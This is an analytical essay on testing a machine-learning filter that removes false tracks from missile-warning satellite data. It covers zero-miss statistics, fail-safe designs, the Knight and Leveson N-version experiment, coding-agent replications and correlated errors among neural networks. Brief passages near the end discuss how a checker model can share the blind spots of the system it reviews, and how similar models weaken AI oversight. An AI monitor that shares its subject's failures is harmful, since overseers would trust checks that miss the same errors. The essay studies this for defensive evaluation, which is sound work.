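Even 3,000 launches without a miss would be weak evidence that the filter would work in a large attack. Missile tests usually take place one at a time, often from the same few sites. In a mass attack, hundreds of missiles might rise within minutes from bases that had never launched one before. Their plumes could appear close together or overlap, and the tracking software might join detections of different missiles into one impossible path, which the filter could then reject as noise. An attacker might also use decoys, interfere with the satellites, or fire missiles that the satellites had never recorded in a test.

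Regional wars provide launches in groups, but these add less evidence than their numbers suggest. If the filter accepts one missile of a certain type, fired in clear weather, it will probably accept the next nine from the same place. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of independent cases. For n launches in groups of k, with a correlation of r between results in the same group, it is roughly

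n / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If 3,000 launches come in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, they carry about as much information as 545 independent launches. A test with no misses would then support a miss rate below about 1 in 180, rather than the 1 in 1,000 that 3,000 independent launches would support.

In a mass attack, the filter's miss rate for single launches matters less than the danger that one feature of the attack, such as a new type of motor or a crowded scene, leads it to reject most of the tracks together. If the filter rejected one missile in 1,000 at random and an enemy fired 200, the crew would almost certainly see at least 199 of them, and the warning would hardly suffer. The filter could pass thousands of tests on ordinary single launches without ever encountering a feature that causes it to reject many tracks at once.

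The ordinary miss rate matters much more in an attack with one missile, or a few from a submarine, because the remaining tracks may be too few to raise the alarm. Evaluators should therefore report results separately for single launches and for salvos. For salvos, they will have to rely mostly on simulation, which has the limits already described, and on safeguards that work even if the classifier is wrong.

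### Making the filter fail safely

Several safeguards could limit the harm from a wrong rejection. The public record on Northrop's filter covers very few of them, though the Space Force may have included others without disclosing them.

| Safeguard | What is public about Northrop's filter |
|---|---|
| Lowering a track's priority instead of deleting it | Stengel says doubtful tracks go to an operator; the treatment of others is unclear |
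| Abstaining on unfamiliar tracks | Nothing |
| Running unseen beside the old system | A study on past tracks, but no account of a live trial |
| Inserting simulated launches | Nothing |
| Auditing rejected tracks | Nothing |
| Bypassing the filter when many tracks appear together | Nothing |

The filter could lower the priority of unlikely tracks by sorting the list by score and leaving them at the bottom. Every track stays on the list, so a crew member who has another reason to look, such as a call from a radar site, can find it at once. But crews under pressure may never reach the bottom, which would have the same effect as deleting those tracks. The system should therefore raise a track's priority automatically when new evidence arrives. If a second satellite detects the same object, or if the object starts to accelerate, the track should move to the top even if its first score was very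 low.

**Abstention.** A filter abstains when it passes a track to a person without classifying it. Designers often set it to abstain when the score is near the middle of the range, but an unfamiliar track can receive an extreme score. To catch such tracks, the filter needs a separate measure of how closely a track resembles its training data. For example, it can compare the track's features with those of the most similar training tracks and abstain if even these are too different.

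Designers could set the limit so that 5 per cent of the ordinary false tracks that the filter would have rejected go to the crew instead. At the published rates, this would add about nine tracks a day to the 43 that the crew already sees. The extra work is small for the protection it offers against a new weapon. However, the comparison uses the same features as the classifier, so a new missile with a dim, short-lived motor could look just like a familiar patch of bright cloud, and the filter would not abstain.

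The comparison with past tracks can also help the operator who receives the abstention. *Intelligent Decision Support for Target Tracking Analysis and Characterization* presents a research system for infrared satellite data that combines a probabilistic classifier and a false-data filter with a tool for comparing a track with historical ones. The system was meant to support an analyst, not replace one. An operator who can see the closest past cases can judge whether they resemble the current one, which is not possible from a score alone.

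In shadow testing, developers run a new filter on live data while the crew keeps using the old system and sees none of the new filter's results. The developers later compare the filter's decisions with what actually happened. Its mistakes do no harm during the test, and it is tested on current satellites and weather instead of archived data. Because the Space Force planned to add Northrop's filter without disturbing the existing algorithms, a shadow test should have been technically possible.

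A one-month shadow test with 6,500 tracks would show whether the filter removes 70 or 80 per cent of false tracks, with a statistical uncertainty of about one percentage point either way. Measuring the miss rate would take far longer. At five real events a month, a year without a miss would show only that the filter loses fewer than about one in 22. With 1,000 independent launches a year, it would show fewer than one in 330. The benefit will be obvious long before the evidence on safety is in, which is likely to create pressure to end a trial early.

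**Simulated launches.** Simulated data let a warning centre test the filter on events that have not occurred, including salvos. Engineers could feed the data into the software just before the filter, or stimulate the satellites' own sensors. Kane describes a plan to stimulate sensors, Project Paladin, which won funding in the same competition as the filter. It would put a spacecraft in orbit to recreate various scenarios for ground- and space-based sensors and for the communications that link them to users. The Space Force presented it as a way to train operators and stress the tracking system, and has not publicly connected it with the filter.

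Stimulating the sensors tests more of the chain than a software test does, because the signal passes through every later step. It also creates a greater risk of a false alarm, since the satellite detects a real signal. Officers could not dismiss the simulated attack by checking the sensors directly, which is how they dismissed the false alarm of November 1979. Staff at every command post would need to know about the test in advance, through a channel that does not depend on the warning computers.

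Somebody should regularly audit the tracks the filter rejects, starting from launches known from other sources, such as announced space flights, radar records and reports from war zones, and checking what the filter did with each. This is much more efficient than picking rejected tracks at random. If the filter missed one launch in 100, only about one in 96,000 rejected tracks would be a real launch, and at the published rates reviewers would have to read every rejected track for a year and a half to find one. Starting from known launches also catches those that the archive labels wrongly, but it cannot find a launch that nobody else noticed.

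A bypass could switch the filter off when many tracks appear at once, so that the crew sees them all. Under normal conditions the filter saves the crew a lot of work, because nearly every track is false. In a mass attack, nearly every track would be real. At the published rate, an average of fewer than one false track would appear every five minutes, while an attack might add 200 real ones. The filter would have few false tracks to remove, and the same error repeated across the real ones could hide the attack.

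Choosing the number of tracks that triggers the bypass is difficult. If false tracks arrived at random, five or more would appear in the same minute only about once in three years. But clutter often has a common cause, as it did at Serpukhov-15. A low trigger would therefore waste the crew's time with extra tracks on some sunny days, and perhaps during every large wildfire or regional war. Even so, a wrong rejection would do the most damage when tracks appear in a cluster, and the crew can compare the cluster with the weather, the position of the Sun and the view from another satellite. The display should state clearly that the filter is off, because a crew used to seeing only the more likely tracks might otherwise take every new one for a missile.

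## Do separately written programs fail separately? The Knight and Leveson experiment

One way to guard against errors in a missile-warning filter is to run a second filter built by another team. If the two fail independently, they will rarely make the same mistake, and the crew can take a disagreement as a sign that something is wrong. Software engineers proposed this for ordinary programs in the 1970s. An N-version system runs several independently written programs on the same task and usually takes the majority answer.

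In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Engineers were already using multi-version programming. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish railways used two to control signals, which turned red if the programs disagreed. Some supporters argued that using several versions reduced the testing each one needed. Knight and Leveson chose a test problem close to launch warning, in which a program decides from radar data whether to fire an interceptor at an incoming missile.

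### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The programmers were graduate students and final-year undergraduates, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. All worked from one specification, which Knight and Leveson had rewritten after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities. The program had to read simulated radar echoes, check fifteen conditions (such as whether a set of echoes fits inside a circle of a given radius) and decide whether to launch. Each student worked alone and was told not to discuss the project. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the screening would not remove the same errors from all of them.

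Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 versions on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been run on several million. A version failed a case if it crashed or if any of its 241 results was wrong. Only one of the 241 was the launch decision, so a version could fail a case and still get that decision right. Knight and Leveson estimated that a real system would take about twenty years to encounter a million cases this unusual.

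The individual programs were very reliable. Of these, 23 were right in more than 99.9 per cent of cases, including six that never failed. The average program failed about 702 times in the million cases, and the worst failed 9,656 times. But in 1,255 cases at least two programs failed together. Exactly two failed in 551 of these, three in 343, four in 242, and between five and eight in the other 119.

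Some of these coincidences would have happened by chance. If version i fails with probability pᵢ and the failures are independent, the chance that no version fails on a given case is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

The chance P₁ that exactly one version fails is the sum, over all versions, of the chance that only that version fails. If P₀ is the chance that none fails, the chance of a coincidence, meaning two or more versions failing together, is 1 − P₀ − P₁. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates from the published failure rates that independent failures would have produced about 127 coincidences, a tenth of the actual number. Knight and Leveson's test statistic, which measures the gap in standard deviations, was 100.51. A value above 2.33 was enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent level.

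In the published counts, a pair of versions failed together on average in about 13 of the million cases, compared with 0.4 if their failures had been independent. By the formula given earlier for two sensors, that corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.02. Even a correlation this small accounts for nearly all the joint failures, because each program failed so rarely on its own.

A majority vote among three versions would still have removed about 95 per cent of a single version's failures. In an average group of three, at least two versions failed together in about 37 cases, compared with about one if they had failed independently.

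### The mistakes they shared

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the code, and about half of them involved two or more programs. One shared fault was in a check of whether three echoes lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer handled only one of the two angles. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

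In another shared fault, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but computers round numbers, so the results differed in borderline cases. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program but only eight coincident failures, so programs can share a mistake and still seldom fail together.

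Separately written programs can also fail together without sharing a mistake. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analysed the experiment's programs and found that apparently different logical errors produced correlated failures, because some special inputs caused difficulty in several parts of the solution. They doubted that minor changes in how the programmers worked would have helped much.

Separating the programmers did not prevent correlated failures either. These failures involved versions from both universities, which were 3,000 miles apart. The most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as others. Knight and Leveson attributed the two shared faults described above to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, rather than to the specification.

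### The critics and the reply

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students. Nearly five years after the first results, Knight and Leveson quoted and answered these critics' objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Avizienis and Michael Lyu pointed to their own experiment, in which teams wrote six versions in six languages. Of the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that this counted faults in the code, when what mattered was whether programs failed on the same inputs. They could find no test of independence in the UCLA papers. A NASA-led group that included John Kelly, one of Knight and Leveson's critics, did test 20 programs for independence and also rejected it.

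The critics also called the students' work casual and the 200 acceptance tests inadequate. According to the reply, the students had already tested their own programs, and the 200 tests were only a screening. The finished programs failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs, compared with 27 per cent in an experiment by Kelly, though his inputs may have been unusually difficult. Knight and Leveson also cited a study in which even extensive testing tended to miss the faults that caused correlated failures. This is plausible because people who write tests may overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

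Avizienis and Lyu thought a six-page specification left too little room for diversity, since their own ran to 64 pages. But theirs was longer partly because it prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which gave programmers less freedom to differ.

Mark Joseph objected to Knight and Leveson's definition of failure. He argued that an N-version system gives a wrong result only if its versions make similar errors, whereas Knight and Leveson also counted cases in which the failing versions might have disagreed. They replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed. Joseph's point is reasonable for a railway, where the system can turn the signal red when versions disagree. It is weaker for launch warning, where pausing uses up the time left to decide. It hardly applies to a yes-or-no launch decision, because two wrong programs must give the same wrong answer.

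Knight and Leveson had the better argument, because their critics had not shown that a stricter process made failures independent. Their own conclusion was limited to one small program. They claimed only that nobody should calculate the reliability of N-version programming by assuming independence, not that the technique was useless.

### When some inputs are hard for everyone

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) used a model in which inputs differ in difficulty to explain why programs by people who never spoke to each other would fail on the same inputs. In the model, θ(x) is the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input x. If two randomly chosen programmers work separately, the chance that both their programs fail on x is θ(x)². The chance that both fail on a random input is the average of θ(x)² over all inputs.

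The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. The average of θ is p, the failure rate of a typical program, so

P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

The first term is the probability that both programs fail if their failures are independent. The second term is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, one program's failure suggests that the input was hard, which makes the other program's failure more likely.

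Suppose that 99 per cent of inputs are easy and nobody fails on them, but one programmer in ten fails on each of the rest.

| Inputs | Share of all inputs | Chance that one program fails | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 0 | 0 |
| Hard | 1% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| All | 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

If the programs failed independently, they would fail together one time in a million. The true rate is 100 times higher, and the variance of θ accounts for the other 99 in a million. An engineer who knew each program's failure rate but not how the failures were distributed could not detect the difference.

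Hard inputs also limit how much extra versions can help. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, reducing an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000 to below one in a billion would take five versions if failures were independent, but took seventeen when a few inputs were hard. If more than half of all programmers would fail on an input, voting makes failure more likely. When six in ten would fail, a vote among three versions fails 65 per cent of the time, and that rate approaches 100 per cent as versions are added. The sunlit clouds that set off the Soviet satellite system's false alarm in 1983 may have been such an input. If most design teams would have overlooked them, a vote among several teams' programs would have confirmed the false alarm.

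### Making the hard cases differ

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programmers came from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989) considered what happens when a manager forces teams to use different methods, so that each method has its own difficulty function:

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and the two programs then fail together less often than they would if they failed independently. In the example above, suppose a second method also has trouble with 1 per cent of inputs. If none of these are hard for the first method, the two programs never fail together. If half of them are, the programs fail together 50 times in a million. They fail together less often than independent programs would only if fewer than one in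 100 of the inputs that are hard for the first method are also hard for the second.

That condition is hard to meet, and *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* treats a negative covariance as unlikely in practice. For certain systems that need only one working version, Littlewood and Miller worked out the best way to distribute different methods among the versions. For two-out-of-three votes, they found no simple rule that avoided uncheckable assumptions. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* extended the argument to hardware, where varying operating conditions take the place of hard inputs. This is the best theoretical argument for pairing an infrared satellite with a radar instead of having two teams write software for the same satellite, since both programs would face the same clouds.

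The same formula applies to a program and its checker. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes comparing how often a checker misses the builder's own flaws with how often it misses flaws from elsewhere. If it misses the builder's flaws more often, the two share blind spots. Before using a second model to review a filter's dismissals, a warning centre could test it in this way by comparing how often it misses launches that the filter rejected with how often it misses other launches.

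### The beta factor

Safety engineers often represent all of this with one number. The beta factor, β, is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause and therefore disable its backup too. If each of two components fails with probability p, the chance that both fail is roughly

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

When failures are rare, β has almost the same effect as the error correlation has in the two-sensor formula. Unless β is tiny, the first term dominates, so an engineer who sets β ten times too low will underestimate joint failures almost tenfold.

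Engineers seldom have enough joint failures to measure β, so they usually estimate it, often with a checklist covering factors such as physical separation and differences in design. A sensible estimate can still be badly wrong for a particular pair. In the 1986 experiment, the average pair had a β of about 2 per cent. But version 25 failed 97 times, and version 3 failed on 94 of those inputs, a β of 97 per cent. Paired with version 1, version 25 had a β of zero. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single coefficient could describe how programs fail together, for the similar reason that the chance of failure varies from input to input.

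Testing cannot easily replace this judgement. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at very high levels of reliability, and that subjective arguments for independence are too weak to replace experiments. By the rule used earlier for the missile-warning filter, showing that two filters both miss the same launch less than once in a million launches would take about three million launches without a joint miss.

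### The repetition with coding agents

The expense of employing several teams of programmers has always limited N-version programming. AI coding agents, which use language models to write and correct whole programs, have made extra versions cheap. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to five agent systems running 23 models and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 combinations, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and went on to a million random cases. The experiment tested generated code, so it does not measure how learned perception fails.

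In the table, the results for votes among three human-written versions, and both sets of expected results for votes, follow from the published counts.

| In a million tests | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures of one version | 702 | 387 |
| Cases in which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
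| The same, if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
| Average failures of a three-version vote | 37 | 131 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

The agents wrote better individual programs than the students, but voting among the agents' programs worked less well. The comparison is rough because the two experiments generated their random cases differently. Of the 210 possible pairs among the 21 agent versions that failed at least once, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs, and 87 of those 121 pairs came from two different agent systems. Changing the programming language did not make the failures independent either. Shape of Code gets somewhat different expected numbers for each language, but also finds far more coincident failures than chance would produce.

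Most of the overlap came from one mistake in geometry. Three of the fifteen conditions check whether three echoes fit inside a circle of a given radius. In the two that use echoes spaced apart in the sequence, many programs calculated the circle through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them, especially when the points lie almost in a line. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits a smaller group of errors about angles, but the circle mistake looks more like a weakness in the agents' geometry, much like the students' errors in 1986.

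Voting helped, as Ron and colleagues say, but their averages make the benefit look larger than it usually was. One version failed 10,469 times, and without it the average for a single version would be about 173 failures instead of 387, not far above the average of 131 for a vote. They also report that 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three never failed. In 10,296 of these, at least two versions were flawless, so the vote could not have gone wrong. That leaves 1,548 groups that avoided failure because their members' faults did not coincide.

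In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs in five languages for 224 programming-contest problems, then discarded the 40.8 per cent of programs that failed a few basic tests. On average, about 66 per cent of pairs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than chance would explain. For inputs at the limits of what a problem allowed, such as the largest permitted size, the figure was about 72 per cent.

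They also compared the improvement from voting with the improvement expected if the programs failed independently. A single program solved a problem completely 88 per cent of the time, a vote of three 90 per cent and a vote of five 91 per cent. These improvements were 43 and 44 per cent of those expected. When all the versions came from one model, the share fell to 27 per cent for three versions and 24 per cent for five. Asking the models for unconventional solutions made almost no difference.

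The share of the expected gain that combined programs achieve is a poor guide to safety on its own. The students' programs achieved about 95 per cent of it, counted per test, but still left more than 30 times as many failures as independent programs would have. Most of the models that Nogueira and colleagues tested were small or already outdated in 2026, and the stronger ones failed in more distinctive ways, so newer models might do better when combined. But programs written by the same model still tended to fail together, even for the strongest models, so a team that wants to check several versions against one another should not generate them all with one model.

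## Do separately trained networks fail separately? Experiments on image recognition

Separately trained neural networks fail on the same images far more often than chance would explain, and in experiments their errors overlap much more than those of the students' programs did in 1986. Most image recognition uses neural networks, which learn their decision rules from examples. Two teams therefore cannot write the same geometry mistake into those rules, but they may train their networks on the same examples, and some images are hard for almost any network to recognise. If a warning centre used a second learned filter to check the first one's dismissals, the centre would recover only the launches that the first filter dismissed and the second recognised.

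### Letters and small photographs

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) reports an early direct test. The researchers wanted to know whether a carmaker could prove a self-driving car safe with less testing by giving it two perception systems instead of one. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters, and other pairs to sort 32-pixel-wide photographs into ten classes of animals and machines. Then they measured how often both networks in a pair got the same image wrong.

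The two networks could differ in their training images, in their design (one had an extra layer) and in the rule for drawing their random starting weights. The table shows four of the eight combinations, each averaged over ten runs.

| Training data | Design and starting rule | Letters: error correlation | Letters: accuracy | Photographs: error correlation | Photographs: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
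| Same | Both the same | 0.71 | 91.2% | 0.73 | 72.3% |
| Same | Different design | 0.71 | 91.1% | 0.74 | 72.1% |
| Separate | Both the same | 0.58 | 89.7% | 0.66 | 66.1% |
| Separate | Both different | 0.58 | 89.6% | 0.65 | 66.3% |

Only separate training data made a clear difference, and changing the design or the starting rule had little effect. Statistical tests rejected independent failure for all eight combinations.

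Even the effect of separate data may be smaller than it looks. Gottschalk and colleagues write that every network trained on half of the available images, to keep the comparison fair. If so, a network's accuracy could not depend on whether its partner saw the same half. Yet accuracy on the photographs was 72 per cent with shared data and 66 per cent with separate data, so the networks with shared data probably saw more images. A network trained on fewer images makes more errors that its partner does not share, which would lower the correlation even if it made no difference which images each network saw.

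The correlation varied much more with the networks' confidence. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the test images into eight equal groups by how evenly the networks spread their probability over the possible answers. In the most confident groups, the correlation was 0.99 or 1.0, so when one network was wrong, the other almost always was too. In the least confident group, it fell to between 0.23 and 0.45, still too high for their errors to be independent.

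A safety check needs the opposite pattern, because a filter dismisses a track outright when the score is extreme, and a second network would be least likely to disagree with the first on those errors. However, some of the confident errors may not have been errors. A handwritten capital I and a small l can look identical, so two networks could both read the shape sensibly and still disagree with the label.

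### Training networks to make different errors

Since separate training had not made the networks independent, Gottschalk and colleagues tried to force them apart. Whenever one network got a training image wrong, the other received a penalty that depended on q, the probability it gave to the same wrong answer:

penalty = −ln(1 − q)

The penalty is about 0.1 when q is 0.1, and 2.3 when q is 0.9. Training then had to balance this penalty against ordinary accuracy.

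A moderate penalty helped a little. On the letters it lowered the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the accuracy of the pair's combined answer by almost one percentage point, from 93.5 per cent. A much heavier penalty lowered the correlation to just below 0.3 but reduced the networks' average accuracy from 91 to 72 per cent. With five networks, a heavy penalty left one at 91 per cent and reduced the others to between 39 and 73. The networks then made different errors partly because some had become bad at the task. Another version of the penalty produced negative correlations but improved the combined answers less than the first version did.

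Giving each network a different view worked better. Gottschalk and colleagues rotated three-dimensional models of handwritten digits to five angles and trained one network on the flat image from each angle. The average error correlation was about 0.24, without any penalty. Combining the five networks raised accuracy to 89 per cent, from 82 per cent for the best single network. Combining five ordinary letter networks had raised it only from 91 to 92 per cent.

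Even with those five views, the networks' errors were far from independent. All five networks were wrong on about 3 per cent of the digits, compared with roughly 0.09 per cent if their errors had been unrelated. Using different views lowered the correlation, but it also made digits harder to read when the angle was awkward. Adding the penalty did not help further.

### What a correlation of 0.58 does to a pair

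The formula given earlier for two sensors, p² + ρ × p × (1 − p), also gives the chance that two networks fail together, where p is each network's failure rate and ρ is their error correlation. In a safe system p is tiny, so 1 − p is almost exactly one. Gottschalk and colleagues therefore use the approximation

P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

With p at 1 in 1,000 and ρ at 0.58, the first term is 5.8 in 10,000 and the second is one in a million. The pair fails together in about 5.8 cases in 10,000, or 580 times as often as it would if the failures were independent. Adding the second network removes less than half of the failures. Even a correlation of 0.01 limits the improvement to about a hundredfold, however reliable each network is on its own.

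This calculation is only an illustration, because the correlation of 0.58 comes from weak networks that got one letter in ten wrong. Nobody knows whether it would hold for networks that fail once in 1,000 cases. It might fall, if the remaining errors were peculiar to each network, or it might equally rise, if they came from the few inputs that every network gets wrong. The students' programs, which failed in 0.07 per cent of cases, had an average correlation of only about 0.02, but they were hand-written code for a different problem.

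### Proving that two networks are independent

Redundancy appeals to engineers partly because it could reduce testing. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated that proving directly that a car's perception is much safer than a human driver would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images. Labelling them would cost more than a trillion euros, about a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. Two independent systems that back each other up would need only about 52 million images, because each could have a much higher failure rate. If the two systems' failures had a correlation of 0.01, the requirement would rise to at least 15 billion images.

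So the saving depends on showing that the correlation is extremely low, and this takes data too. Suppose the pair must fail together less than about once in a million cases. Two independent networks that each fail once in 1,000 would achieve this. But the term ρp must then be no larger than p², so ρ must be no larger than p, or 0.001. When the true correlation is zero, the standard error of an estimate from N cases is about 1/√N. To be 95 per cent confident that ρ is below 0.001, testers need

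1.645 / √N ≤ 0.001, which gives N ≥ 2.7 million

Testing the pair directly would take about three million cases by the zero-failure bound used for the missile-warning filter, so proving independence saves almost no testing. The standard-error formula is also less suited to rare errors than to frequent ones, so the real number of cases needed for rare errors is probably higher.

The difficulty in measuring whether two missile-warning filters make the same errors lies almost entirely with real launches. A filter that removes 80 per cent of false tracks still gets one in five wrong, so testing two such filters on 1,000 false tracks, less than a week's supply at the published rate, would measure the correlation between their errors to within a few hundredths. But if each filter misses one launch in 1,000, each would miss only about three in a test on 3,000 launches, too few to show whether they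 tend to miss the same ones. A developer could therefore honestly report a low correlation on false tracks without knowing anything about the correlation between missed launches, which are the errors that matter most.

### Object detectors in a driving simulator

The networks that Gottschalk and colleagues tested only had to name the object in an image. A detector must also locate it, and may miss real objects or report objects that aren't there. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) tested combinations of detectors on 2,000 scenes from a driving simulator. In one set-up, up to five different models processed the same image. In the other, one model processed images from up to five cameras, mounted 30 centimetres apart across the front of the car.

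They defined two measures that don't depend on how the system combines the detectors' answers. For each image, they listed every real object and every false detection, then calculated

coverage = 1 − average share of the list on which every detector is wrong

certainty = 1 − average share of the list on which at least one detector is wrong

Suppose an image shows a person, a bicycle and a dog. Two detectors both find the person, only one finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog. Certainty is one third, and coverage is two thirds because at least one detector is right about two of the three objects. A judge who always knew which detector to believe would also score two thirds, so no voting rule can do better.

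| Number of models or cameras | Different models: coverage | Different models: certainty | Different cameras: coverage | Different cameras: certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.806 |
| 2 | 0.904 | 0.725 | 0.845 | 0.767 |
| 3 | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.867 | 0.739 |
| 4 | 0.950 | 0.667 | 0.886 | 0.704 |
| 5 | 0.956 | 0.628 | 0.903 | 0.687 |

Two different models covered as much as one model with five cameras. With the rotated digits, different views helped more than separate training, but those views came from widely different angles, while cameras 30 centimetres apart record nearly the same scene. A second view helps to the extent that it contains information missing from the first.

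Nagao and Machida later compared all 21 pairs of seven models, and their figures also allow a rough estimate of each pair's error correlation. For the models FCOS and SSD, coverage was 0.929 and certainty 0.678, so both were wrong on 7.1 per cent of objects and at least one was wrong on 32.2 per cent. The average of these two percentages is the pair's mean error rate, 19.6 per cent, because their sum counts each shared error twice and every other error once. Two independent detectors, each with that error rate, would both be wrong on 3.9 per cent of objects. If the two models err equally often, the difference between 7.1 and 3.9 per cent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2.

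| Pair | Coverage | Certainty | Estimated error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model (YOLOv8n), two cameras | 0.845 | 0.767 | 0.75 |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, two versions of one family | 0.855 | 0.768 | 0.72 |
| YOLOv8n and SSD | 0.847 | 0.725 | 0.64 |
| RetinaNet and FCOS, with the same type of feature extractor | 0.913 | 0.749 | 0.42 |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 0.904 | 0.726 | 0.41 |
| FCOS and SSD | 0.929 | 0.678 | 0.20 |

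Adding a newer version of the same model helped little more than adding a second camera. On average, models with different designs do cover more of each other's errors, as Nagao and Machida conclude. But SSD, which is from outside the YOLO family, still shared most of its errors with YOLOv8n, so a team cannot judge a pair from its designs alone. The team has to measure the pair's shared errors on the kind of images the models will process in service, because a simulator's images may be hard for different reasons from real ones.

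### Voting to raise an alarm and voting to dismiss one

A working system has to combine several detectors' answers into one, and Nagao and Machida compared three rules for doing this. Under the first, the system reports an object if any detector finds it. The second, which they call consensus, requires at least half of the detectors to find it, so two out of four are enough. The third requires all of them to find it.

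They scored the results by mean average precision, a standard measure from 0 to 1 that rewards finding objects and penalises false detections. With four models, the three rules scored 0.588, 0.609 and 0.493. The best was only slightly better than RetinaNet alone, which scored 0.588. Combining cameras made the score worse under every rule, partly because an object appears in a slightly different place in each camera's image. High coverage means at least one member of the group had the right answer, but voting often fails to select it.

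As with two sensors, a rule that makes alarms easier to raise also makes them harder to dismiss. If any one of three filters can raise an alarm, all three must agree to dismiss it. A specification that calls only for "unanimous agreement" could therefore describe the design least likely to miss a launch, if the filters must agree to dismiss an alarm, or the design most likely to miss one, if they must agree to raise it.

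The table assumes that each of three filters misclassifies one in 1,000 real launches and one in 1,000 false tracks. The correlation between pairs doesn't fully determine how often all three fail together, so the correlated columns also assume that all the errors fall on a small set of hard cases, where each filter is wrong 58 per cent of the time.

| Rule | Launches dismissed, independent errors | Launches dismissed, correlation 0.58 | False alarms, independent errors | False alarms, correlation 0.58 |
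|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any filter can raise an alarm | 1 in a billion | 0.3 in 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 1.6 in 1,000 |
| Two of three decide | 3 in a million | 1.1 in 1,000 | 3 in a million | 1.1 in 1,000 |
| All must agree to raise an alarm | 3 in 1,000 | 1.6 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 0.3 in 1,000 |

When errors are strongly correlated, a majority vote is slightly worse than a single filter, because the majority is usually wrong on hard cases. Requiring all three filters to agree before a dismissal still cuts lost launches to a third. This is a useful improvement, but an engineer who assumed independent errors would have expected a millionfold one.

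Correlation also means that this rule leaves fewer false tracks for the crew, because filters that err together disagree less often. In the letter experiment, all five networks were right on 85 per cent of the images, whereas independent errors would have made it 62 per cent. Suppose a warning centre ran two filters, each of which removes 80 per cent of false tracks, and dismissed a track only if both filters judged it false. At the published rate of false tracks, the crew would see about 58 a day with a correlation of 0.58, compared with 43 for one filter and 78 for two independent ones. The figure of 0.58 is easier to justify here, because filters that get one false track in five wrong err about as often as the networks in the experiments.

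It is therefore sensible to require the networks to agree before the filter dismisses a track, because even a small reduction in missed launches is worth fifteen extra tracks a day. This reasoning does not apply at the top of the chain, where a false alarm could start a war.

### Do better models err more alike?

The networks of 2021 were tiny by current standards, but evidence from language models suggests that better models have more errors in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they were more accurate, came from the same developer, or had the same basic design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors became more similar as accuracy rose, even after correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Similarity increased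 only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend, and the cause remains unclear.

There is good evidence that large models still share errors on images, but much less evidence that they share more of them as they improve. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 models that answer questions about pictures. The average error correlation was 0.67 between models of the same family and 0.53 between models of different families. By one statistical measure, the 17 models together provided less information than three independent voters would. These correlations are close to those among the small networks that Gottschalk and colleagues trained, although the tasks are too different for a strict comparison.

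Some of the overlap comes from wrong labels. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, tested 66 classifiers on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. All 66 disagreed with the label on the same 1,892 images. Guo checked these against a careful relabelling by people. Of those with a clear verdict, 61 per cent had a wrong label, compared with 11 per cent of the whole set. Only 11 per cent were correctly labelled pictures of a single object that none of the 66 could name.

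Wrong labels can also make better models look more alike than they are, for example when 1 per cent of the labels in a test are wrong and two models make independent errors on the rest.

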